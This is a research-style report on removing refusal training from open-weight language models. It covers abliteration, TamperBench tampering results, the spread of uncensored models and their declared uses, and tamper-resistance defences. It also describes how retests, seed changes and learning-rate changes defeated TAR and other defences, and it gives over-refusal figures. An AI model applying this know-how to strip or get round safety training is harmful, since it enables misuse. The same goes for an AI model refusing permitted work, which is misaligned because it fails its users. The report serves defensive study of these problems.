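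## How easily refusal training is removed

Refusal training is the usual safeguard inside an open-weight model, so its removal directly tests the first two predictions, about why people remove safeguards and how the results spread.

### Why the knowledge survives

Developers mostly teach models to refuse by comparing answers. People or another AI model pick the best of several answers to the same request, which for a harmful request is a refusal. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

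A model writes its answer one token, or piece of text, at a time, so much of the effect of refusal training falls on the opening words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked for malware. Before refusal training, it gives a 70 per cent probability to an answer that begins "Sure" and 1 per cent to one that begins "I can't". Afterwards, the figures are 1 and 97 per cent. Once the answer has begun with "I can't", an apology is the most likely continuation. But the training may have barely changed what the model would write after "Sure". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a call for safety training that goes "more than just a few tokens deep".

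Refusal training rewards the model for declining, whether or not it is able to help, and the model needs much of the same chemistry or programming knowledge for harmless questions. Its ability to help with harmful requests should therefore survive the training, and several studies that Young reviews looked inside models and found evidence of this. One found that a model trained against toxic language could still produce it and had only learned to bypass that ability. Another estimated that the weights critical to safety make up about 3 per cent of a model and are separate from those it needs for useful work. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single pattern in a model's internal activity largely controlled refusal in 13 chat models. Strengthening the pattern caused refusals, and suppressing it stopped them while leaving most other behaviour intact.

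There is also evidence that models detect harmful requests separately from refusing them. Their answers show a similar separation. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from CTC West Point, a US military research centre on terrorism, describes a trial in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models. In 15 per cent of the answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content anyway.

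The article describes refusals as a thin layer on top of a capable model, which would also explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens them. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts gives it thousands of examples of doing what the user asked and none of declining. Nothing in that training preserves the refusals, and a small change in the right weights may be enough to weaken them.

### TamperBench

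TamperBench, a test suite by Hossain and colleagues, is the best comparison of how much tampering refusals withstand. Of its nine kinds of tampering, two are harmless fine-tuning, six are malicious fine-tuning, and one alters the model's internal representations while it runs. For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers made 40 attempts with different settings. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10 per cent. This limit is relative, so a model that starts at 45 per cent must still score at least 40.5.

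The cap excludes models that agree to everything but have lost the ability to help. Without the cap, one model's test score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model might look very dangerous if the researchers counted only refusals, but it would be of little use to a criminal.

The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. In the version with a scoring rubric, an automated judge gives a refusal 0. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and how convincing it is, then rescales the average of the two ratings to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 4 and 5 scores 0.875. A model's score is its average over many harmful requests, so 0.74 could mean that it answered about three-quarters of them perfectly or all of them fairly well.

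All 21 models, including five whose developers had added training meant to resist removal, exceeded 0.74 under the tampering that worked best on each. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. One Llama model averaged 0.35 after it, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 21 models are small by current standards, but in preliminary tests a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

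The researchers also tampered with versions of the same models that had never been through chat training, which teaches a model to refuse. After tampering, the chat versions were not clearly safer, so refusal training left at most a small lasting trace. In the Llama family, both versions refused about equally often, and the chat versions scored slightly higher for harmfulness because they wrote better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the chat versions stayed somewhat less harmful. One averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, against 0.84 for its counterpart without chat training.

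The score can overstate danger because it measures an answer's detail and conviction, not its accuracy. A fluent recipe that doesn't work can score close to 1. The results are also the best of many attempts by specialists. A beginner would probably do worse, but could download a specialist's version instead.

Removal is also cheap. CTC West Point reports that someone reduced the refusals of a 70-billion-weight model to about 1 per cent for less than $200, and that large models have lost their refusals within days of release. Newer models are not consistently harder to alter. Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs, applying the same limited effort to every model. Depending on the pair and the method, the newer release kept between 26 percentage points fewer refusals and 37 points more than the older one. Someone who put in more effort might remove more refusals from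 any of these models.

### What removal costs in ability

If removing refusal ruined the model, that would offer some protection, since C in the inequality B > C + pF includes any ability the holder loses. The measured losses are mostly small. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives six models' scores on 1,000 general-knowledge questions before and after researchers suppressed refusal. Four models scored slightly higher afterwards. The largest fall was from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent, and a difference of about a point on a test of this size could easily be chance.

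Multiple-choice questions can miss other damage, such as rambling or broken answers. In a 2025 test of 20 altered models, described in the next part, 3.2 per cent of answers were errors or nonsense, while five unaltered models produced none. CTC West Point adds that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models, whose performance can suffer noticeably. Still, a loss of a few per cent will deter hardly anyone who wants to remove the refusals.

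Removing refusals makes a model more willing to help with unsafe requests but not much more capable, so a weak model remains a poor assistant. In one study that Young reviews, removal raised the share of unsafe requests a model complied with from 10 to 47 per cent, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

That is less reassuring than it was a year ago, because the underlying models have improved. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, can build complete cyberattack tools without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against the safeguarded Claude models tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, but the US government's AI testing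 centre also judged GLM-5.3 very capable at hacking.

### Counting uncensored models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for terms that suggest somebody has removed a model's safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories (entries that hold a model's files). He then gave the same 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models from the main families and to five unaltered ones. Nearly all the requests were plain questions with no trickery.

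The altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. An AI judge sorted the answers into compliant and non-compliant, and its labels matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300. Larger altered models were no more compliant than smaller ones. The comparison is somewhat loose, because it included only five unaltered models and one of them complied with 39 per cent of the requests, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. Tech Against Terrorism's trial, which used different questions, included two models without refusals, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

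Counts of uncensored models vary a good deal because each includes different things:

| Source | Date of count | Models | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2025 | 11,598 | Compressed copies, and models that never had refusal training |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Anything matching a list of search terms, one of which is "roleplay" |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | 3,471, plus 8,164 repackaged copies | Models posted since January 2024 |
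| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by one method |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three tags that indicate removal |

The widest count is misleading in one respect because its most popular entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is a Mistral model that the developer released without any safeguards to remove.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 models altered by abliteration, a method that edits the weights directly instead of training the model further, up from about 600 in an earlier count for 2024. Some of that rise could come from people switching methods, but the number of uncensored models of all kinds was growing too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the number of newly created ones grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025, although Sokhansanj saw growth slow in the middle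 of that year. The July figure, from Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), uses a different definition from NPR's, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

### Few suppliers, many downloads

The second prediction was that a small number of people would produce most of the uncensored models and that most users would simply download one. Sokhansanj's figures fit this well. The 8,608 repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts and had been downloaded at least 43.1 million times. Five accounts supplied 60.6 per cent of those downloads, and 20 supplied 85.8 per cent. The largest account, apparently run by one person, hosted 1,593 repositories.

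Download counts can overstate the number of users, since the same user may download a model again for each new computer. One ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads. But even if every user had downloaded uncensored models a hundred times, there would still have been about 431,000 users, or about 330 for each account that posted such a model.

The accounts with the most downloads do not necessarily remove the refusals themselves, since several specialise in converting other people's models into formats that run on home computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that about three-quarters of its models were compressed versions of other uncensored models, while it traced 1,620 to training on uncensored data and 548 to abliteration. One removal therefore tends to lead to many copies, in sizes that suit different machines. This supports the prediction more directly than the concentration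 of downloads does.

The number of producers may not stay small for much longer. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that removing refusal training used to take a senior data scientist, but now anybody with a $400 laptop can do it. An automated tool can finish in a few minutes. If making an uncensored model becomes as easy as finding one, more people will make their own, and those who never post the result won't appear in any count. For now, nobody has evidence that private removal is common, and downloading is still easier.

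### What people want them for

Because these models run on private computers, nobody can observe most of their use. The nearest thing to a survey covers what the models are for, according to the people who posted them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* sorted the descriptions and tags into ten groups, which overlap:

| Declared purpose | Models |
| --- | --- |
| General uncensored use | 5,056 |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 |
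| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Sex is by far the most common specific purpose. The same was true of 52 websites the researchers found running on uncensored models, of which 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Most of this material is probably legal for adults in many countries, but the researchers also found services that involved child sexual abuse material.

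Criminals use these models. The researchers found 32 listings about them on three underground forums, where experienced members helped newcomers build cheap substitutes for commercial crime tools. NPR reports that a cybercrime forum user who wanted an AI for scam calls was referred to a tool that automatically removes refusal training. It also reports that somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. Stokel-Walker found models on Hugging Face whose descriptions advertised them for offensive hacking.

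Some users have legitimate reasons to remove refusals. Security researchers need a model that will discuss attacks, and the police may use one to simulate a terrorist plot. Other users object to the refusals themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a removal tool, told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Few drivers bypassed the seat-belt interlock on principle, but there is no comparable figure for how many people remove AI refusals on principle.

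These reports are anecdotes, and the declared purposes describe models rather than users. A novelist or a fraudster might use a model intended for "general uncensored use", and someone else might download it and never run it. The evidence shows that all these groups exist but not how large each one is.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The first prediction was that, of two equally popular and capable models, the one that declines more harmless requests would attract more uncensored copies. Some recent models decline many such requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on questions about biological research, including 12 harmless ones asked five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless questions 91.7 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7 per cent. Twelve questions are few, and developers are especially cautious about biology because of the risk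 of biological weapons, so these rates are weak evidence about refusals in general.

Both Claude models are hosted, so their users can't remove the refusals. Two open-weight models in the same test, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1, refused almost nothing in the standard wording, even though not all the questions were harmless. With one alternative wording, their refusal rates rose to 35.6 and 31.1 per cent. If this pattern holds outside biology, the most irritating refusals are in models that users can't tamper with. An irritated biologist might switch to an open-weight model and have no reason to remove its refusals.

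People also make uncensored copies of models with weak safeguards. They posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within weeks, although simple tricks already got past its safeguards most of the time. This is only mild evidence against the prediction, because an altered copy saves the user from repeating the trick in every conversation, and a model with weak safeguards against harmful requests may still refuse some harmless ones.

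A proper test would compare models of similar ability and check whether those that refuse a larger share of harmless requests have more uncensored copies per download of the original. No such comparison has appeared. Raw counts of uncensored copies are not enough, because they mainly reflect popularity. Qwen's share of uncensored models rose from 16.6 to 32.1 per cent after March 2025, which Sokhansanj attributes to wider use, good multilingual ability and thorough documentation. The first prediction therefore remains open, while the second has held up so far.

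*Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 1,390 models, about 12 per cent of the total, whose declared purpose was coding, medicine or offensive cybersecurity, professional tasks in which a cautious model is likely to refuse legitimate questions. Developers could probably win back some of these models' users by reducing false refusals. Doing so needn't reduce general ability. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports negligible changes on standard tests after researchers reworded the refusals in the training examples to reduce false ones.

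Making a model more trusting of researchers could make it less safe, though, because it can't check who is asking and would also become more trusting of people who pretend to be researchers. In Tech Against Terrorism's trial, models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

Reducing false refusals would not help people who want sexual role-play, the declared purpose of about 30 per cent of the models, because developers who prohibit it refuse those requests deliberately. Allowing legal adult fiction might reduce demand for uncensored copies more than any improvement in how models handle biology or coding questions, although nobody has tested that either.

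Removing the refusals that annoy someone usually removes others too, so the reason for the removal matters less than it might seem. Similarly, factory guards that workers defeat for one job often stay defeated afterwards. An uncensored model made for writing erotic stories will generally also answer questions about explosives, and people with no interest in the stories can use it.

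## Training open models to resist modification

Refusal training is easy to remove because it does not prepare the model for further training by whoever holds the weights. Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive such training. Five of the models in TamperBench already had one, and tampering still defeated all five. The third prediction was that safeguards inside open weights would delay their removal but not prevent it, so it matters whether those five results were typical.

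### Making harmful training fail

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) set out the goal of making a published model so hard to fine-tune for a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch. The fine-tuning could require more examples, more computing or both. In a small experiment, they trained an older type of language model so that it could still learn to classify people's professions but largely could not learn to identify their gender.

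Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them "sufficiently onerous".

An attacker needs a model that is both willing to help and competent. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen defences and finds that each is mainly meant to deny the attacker one of these qualities. Twelve use "anchoring", which is meant to make harmful training ineffective. The other three use "self-destruction", which lets harmful training work but is meant to make it ruin the model's general ability. Some nuclear weapons similarly wreck their own components if a thief tries to reach them. Unlike a thief with a single weapon, though, an attacker who ruins a model can start again from a clean copy.

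### Four templates

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text it should produce. For a single word, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave that word. In the earlier malware example, refusal training cut the probability of "Sure" from 70 to 1 per cent, which raised the loss for that word from 0.36 to 4.61. An attacker's fine-tuning lowers it again.

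Zloczower and colleagues reduce the fifteen defences to four templates, all of which build on an ordinary alignment loss:

A(w) = S(w) + G(w)

Here w stands for the model's weights, S(w) is the loss on refusing harmful requests, and G(w) is the loss on ordinary tasks. Without G, training could produce a model that is very safe but useless for ordinary tasks.

Six defences try to keep the model safe under limited changes. They minimise

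max A(w + d) + λG(w)

where d can be any change within a set limit, and λ controls how much weight general ability gets. The developer looks for the most damaging change within the limit and trains the model to refuse even then. Some methods apply the changes to the weights and others to the model's internal activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is a distance of 1 and each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction. After 100 steps, the attacker has left the region that the developer prepared for.

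Another approach tries to remove harmful information from the model's internal activity:

A(w) − βH(w) + αU(w)

H(w) is the loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign means that training increases it. U(w) measures how much usable structure remains when the model processes harmful material, and β and α set the strength of the two terms. RepNoise, for instance, pushes the model's activity on harmful material towards random noise. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that methods of this general kind have hidden hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

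Even when information is really removed from a model, the model may not be slow to relearn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves this by constructing a simple model whose internal representation contains no information about the forbidden answers but which learns them in one training step. How fast a model learns also depends on how its weights respond to training, and removing information doesn't control that.

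A developer can also rehearse the attack:

A(w) + λP(w′)

Here w′ is the weights after a simulated attack, and P is a penalty on the result. The penalty is high for anchoring if the attacked model has become more harmful, and for self-destruction if it is still useful. A method called CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training, then teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. The weakness is that the simulated attack is short, while a real one can continue for thousands of steps.

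The remaining template ties harmful learning to loss of ability without simulating an attack:

A(w) + K(w)

The coupling term K(w) rewards weights for which learning to give harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. The SEAM method sets the weights so that changes that lower H also raise G. The SDD method trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that undoing this training should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. Nothing maintains the link between learning harmful answers and losing ordinary abilities once an attacker starts changing the weights.

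### TAR and what happened when others tested it

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which trains against a simulated attack. Their main version tried to keep a model from regaining knowledge relevant to weapons:

1. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, and scrambled its internal representation of hazardous topics.
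2. They simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps.
3. They measured how confidently the attacked version predicted hazardous text, and adjusted the original weights so that such an attack would leave it less confident.
4. In the same adjustment, they penalised any loss of ability on harmless material.
5. They repeated this 750 times with varying attacks.

For biology, they minimised 4T(w′) + R(w), where T is the attacked model's confidence about hazardous text and R is the penalty for damage to harmless abilities. Maximising the attacker's loss had worked badly because the model learned to produce a very large loss in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

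They then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, typically with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The test consisted of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent:

| Subject | Hazardous questions, no defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Harmless questions, no defence | Harmless questions, TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
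| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

With an older method, RMU, accuracy on the biology questions recovered to 64.9 per cent. TAR held up better, but it lowered accuracy on harmless questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

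The averages overstate the protection, since an attacker who tries 26 methods keeps only the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that protection varied against forms of fine-tuning that use less compute and against some settings unlike those simulated in training. They expected later work to fix this easily.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that chance alone could decide whether an attack succeeded. Using TAR's original code, they ran three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 per cent. Each attack's best run raised accuracy from about 25 to over 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score.

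This kind of luck helps the attacker, who needs only one success. RepNoise was fragile in a similar way. Its original tests always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the attacker's best of five runs could make the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

TAR's protection seemed to depend on the attacker's training becoming unstable in its first few steps, and small changes to the training settings overcame it. An early version of the model also still had the hazardous knowledge and, without any retraining, scored above 45 per cent on questions about it when asked in the usual chat format. A later version fixed this but became overly cautious about harmless biology, which would give honest biologists a reason to remove the safeguard.

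*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten earlier defences, including TAR, at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. All ten failed at one or more rates. At the four faster rates, the TAR model needed 66 to 126 steps to reach 60 per cent on the biology questions, while an undefended model needed 10 to 30, partly because it started at 48 per cent and the TAR model at 29. At the slowest rate, the TAR model was still at 31 per cent after 510 steps, but an attacker has no reason to choose that rate.

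### Continuing the attack for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens if the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way. Each attack trained the model three times on the same 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, or 3,375 steps in all. At 21 points during each attack, they measured harmfulness on 1,000 other requests and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

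In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

A model can easily finish above its starting point, because one that refuses nearly everything has little room to become safer. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, the six defended Llama-3.1 models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference.

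Other combinations did better, at least in part. These results are also from the highest learning rate, except that the harmfulness limit in the last row held at all three:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
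| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA, which trains a model to stay stable under limited changes, resisted the attacks on Zephyr throughout. On Qwen3, the attacker got a somewhat harmful model, but it scored little better than guessing on the ability test, so the attack was hardly successful. CTRAP, which is meant to make a model self-destruct, removed only about an eighth of Zephyr's measured ability, and the attacker still got a harmful model.

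VAA succeeded on Zephyr but made the model less capable. Before any attack, the defended model scored 0.425 for general ability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. Few people would choose the defended model if they could download the ordinary version, so the loss of ability would fall mostly on honest users, whom a safeguard shouldn't inconvenience.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination of defence, model and learning rate only once, used a single set of harmful examples and tested no defence that works by removing information. They also adapted some of the defences to new models, and the defences' inventors might have tuned them better. But the attack was deliberately simple and did not exploit any particular defence's weaknesses, so a more inventive attacker could probably do better.

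### The attacker moves second

The developer has to finish the defence before release. The attacker can then study the published weights and decide how long to train. If the developer prepares for 1,000 training steps, the attacker can take 2,000. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot win by training for longer than the attacker, and that a defence has to withstand much more training than the developer used to build it.

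Defense also takes more computation than attack. If TAR simulated one full attack in each of its 750 rounds, its developers ran about 48,000 steps of simulated attack. The attackers in Rosati and colleagues' retest needed at most 126 steps, except at the slowest rate.

The order of moves explains why these defences come without a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that they must fail. Training against short attacks could also help a model resist long ones. The best evidence for this comes from PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It simulates longer attacks, of 300 steps, and saves computing by reusing each result for many rounds of defensive training. The researchers then attacked a PATCHER-trained model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps, using 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. After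 the attack, it complied with 18 per cent of one set of harmful requests, compared with 56 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training.

So some protection far outlasted the rehearsal, but it was weaker against unfamiliar attacks. When the harmful examples came from one other source, models complied with 71 per cent of the same requests after PATCHER and 76 per cent after ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more data, and rehearsing for much longer than 300 steps helped little more. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in this comparison, at 91 per cent, although the researchers may have tuned it less carefully than their own method.

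Rosati and colleagues tried a different approach, SpecDef, which rewrites a model's weights so that it behaves as before but breaks under ordinary training. For example, a toy model might multiply 2 by 3 to get 6. The developer could replace 2 and 3 with 2,000 and 0.003, which also give 6. Adding 0.01 to the second number would change the original model's answer to 6.02, but the rewritten model's answer to 26. Training steps of normal size therefore break the rewritten model. With a strong enough setting, SpecDef stopped every ordinary fine-tuning attack they tried, including attacks on a model with 20 billion weights.

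A broad class of defences that work by slowing training down has a proven limit. An attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, and the extra computation grows only in proportion to the added size. A developer who wants lasting protection would need a method that doesn't rely on slowing training.

### What a delay is worth

Denuvo's delays paid off because games earn most of their money early, whereas an open-weight model can help with a crime just as well years after its release. A delay could still be useful until somebody publishes an equally capable model without a lock, and a lock that held for most of that time would provide nearly all the benefit it could. Henderson and colleagues make a similar point about restricting access to models: malicious users can turn to any equally capable model that is openly available. Casper and colleagues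 cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so the period in which a delay is useful may be fairly short. Software companies, for example, could use those months to fix the flaws the model can find.

The measured delays are much shorter. On suitable hardware, a hundred training steps on a model with 8 billion weights take minutes, or hours at most. Finding an attack that works can take longer. About four months passed between TAR's publication in August 2024 and the first version of Qi and colleagues' retest that December. That gap includes the time spent writing the paper, so it is weak evidence of how fast a motivated attacker would work.

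Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of burglar-resistant safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model could state which kinds of fine-tuning it withstands and for how long. That would be more honest than calling the model tamper-resistant. But a 15-minute delay helps a safe's owner mainly because an alarm can bring the police, and no alarm alerts a developer when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model.

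### Casual misuse

Defenders can reply that these methods don't need to stop everyone. Most people who would misuse a model have little money, skill or patience, and added difficulty or expense may put them off. Qi and colleagues accept that existing methods may make modification harder or more expensive in some cases.

The argument would be strong if everybody had to remove the safeguard themselves, as with trucks, but one person or group can remove it from a model and publish the result for casual users to download. CTC West Point put the cost of removing most refusals from a 70-billion-weight model at less than $200. If tamper resistance made this a hundred times as expensive, the price would be nearly $20,000. That is too much for almost any hobbyist, but 400 enthusiasts could raise it by paying $50 each, and a company or criminal group could pay it alone.

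Resistance is more useful against accidents. A law firm that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on contracts has no reason to download an uncensored copy or search for settings that defeat the protection. Rosati and colleagues distinguish this kind of accidental misuse from attacks by motivated people, and consider slower training desirable for preventing accidents. But slower training could also hinder the firm's work, because SpecDef as they tested it impedes all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that leads many firms to choose an open-weight model. PATCHER left the model able to learn mathematics from further training, so protecting a model doesn't always prevent harmless fine-tuning.

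### The third prediction so far

The evidence supports the prediction. If anything, the prediction overestimated the delay, since several defences barely slowed the attack on Llama-3.1. The main evidence against it comes from PATCHER and from VAA on Zephyr. Neither has faced a long series of attacks designed to defeat it, and VAA's protection came with a large loss of ability.

Attackers may not need to retrain the model, so a safeguard that only resists training may not stop them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known techniques that involve no fine-tuning to raise the success rate of attacks on defended models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that a model with a self-destructive safeguard also gave substantially more harmful answers without being retrained.

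Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by making the model less open. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes releasing most of the weights while protecting a small part that is critical to safety, for instance by encrypting it. Its threat model excludes attackers who bypass or replace that part, because it assumes this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But if the user's computer has to run the encrypted part, it needs the key, and DVD encryption failed because players had to hold the key.

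The strongest evidence against the prediction would be a popular open-weight model whose safeguards withstand skilled attackers for several years, and no such model exists yet. The experiments used models with at most 20 billion parameters and attacks that lasted a few thousand steps. They can show that safeguards fail quickly, but they are too short to show that safeguards would last for years.

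## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, whereas tamper-resistant training tries to block access to what the model has already learned. Like an air bag, filtering has no check that the model's holder can fool, and anyone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model.

### How filtering works

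A developer who wants a model without knowledge of, say, biological weapons goes through six steps:

1. Decide what counts as dangerous, and collect test questions about it and about harmless neighbouring subjects.
2. Sort the training documents. There may be hundreds of millions, so a cheap keyword search comes first, and a small AI classifier reads only the documents that the search picks out.
3. Remove the documents that the classifier scores above a chosen threshold, and fill the gap with other text.
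4. Train the model from scratch on what remains.
5. Use both sets of questions to test what the model has lost.
6. Retrain the model on dangerous material, as an attacker would, and measure how much retraining brings the ability back.

Every filter makes mistakes, and because dangerous documents are rare, most of the documents it removes can be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 2 per cent of the rest. The developer removes 950 dangerous documents and 19,980 harmless ones, and misses 50 dangerous ones. A lower threshold would catch some of those 50 but remove more harmless text. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

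### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford carried out all these steps. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, using unfiltered text for some and filtered text for others. The filtering was meant to keep ordinary biology but remove biology that could help someone make a weapon.

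An AI model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every main training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the total. A milder version sent suspicious documents from the last phase of training to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

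Measuring what the models did not know was harder than expected, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and on that version the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

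The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful material. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as defences of this kind. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it resource-intensive and delicate.

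Filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning. After training on ordinary Wikipedia text, models with circuit breaking soon regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. So a law firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on its contracts is unlikely to restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

But a filtered model can still use dangerous text that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters less if the user could have read and understood the text without help.

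The researchers also tried teaching a model false facts about hazardous biology, hoping these would be harder to correct than ignorance. They found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and the false documents often increased the model's score on the hazardous questions. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the model guess.

### Later tests disagree about durability

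In 2026 three groups tested filtering, each training models in a range of sizes, which shows how the effect changes as models grow. None of these models was larger than those in Deep Ignorance.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing individual words and phrases kept more of the useful text than removing whole documents. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

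These figures describe the models before anyone retrains them. Undoing the word-level filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a method meant to erase knowledge from a trained model. Undoing the document filter, which is closer to the one in Deep Ignorance, took only 1.5 times as many as undoing RMU.

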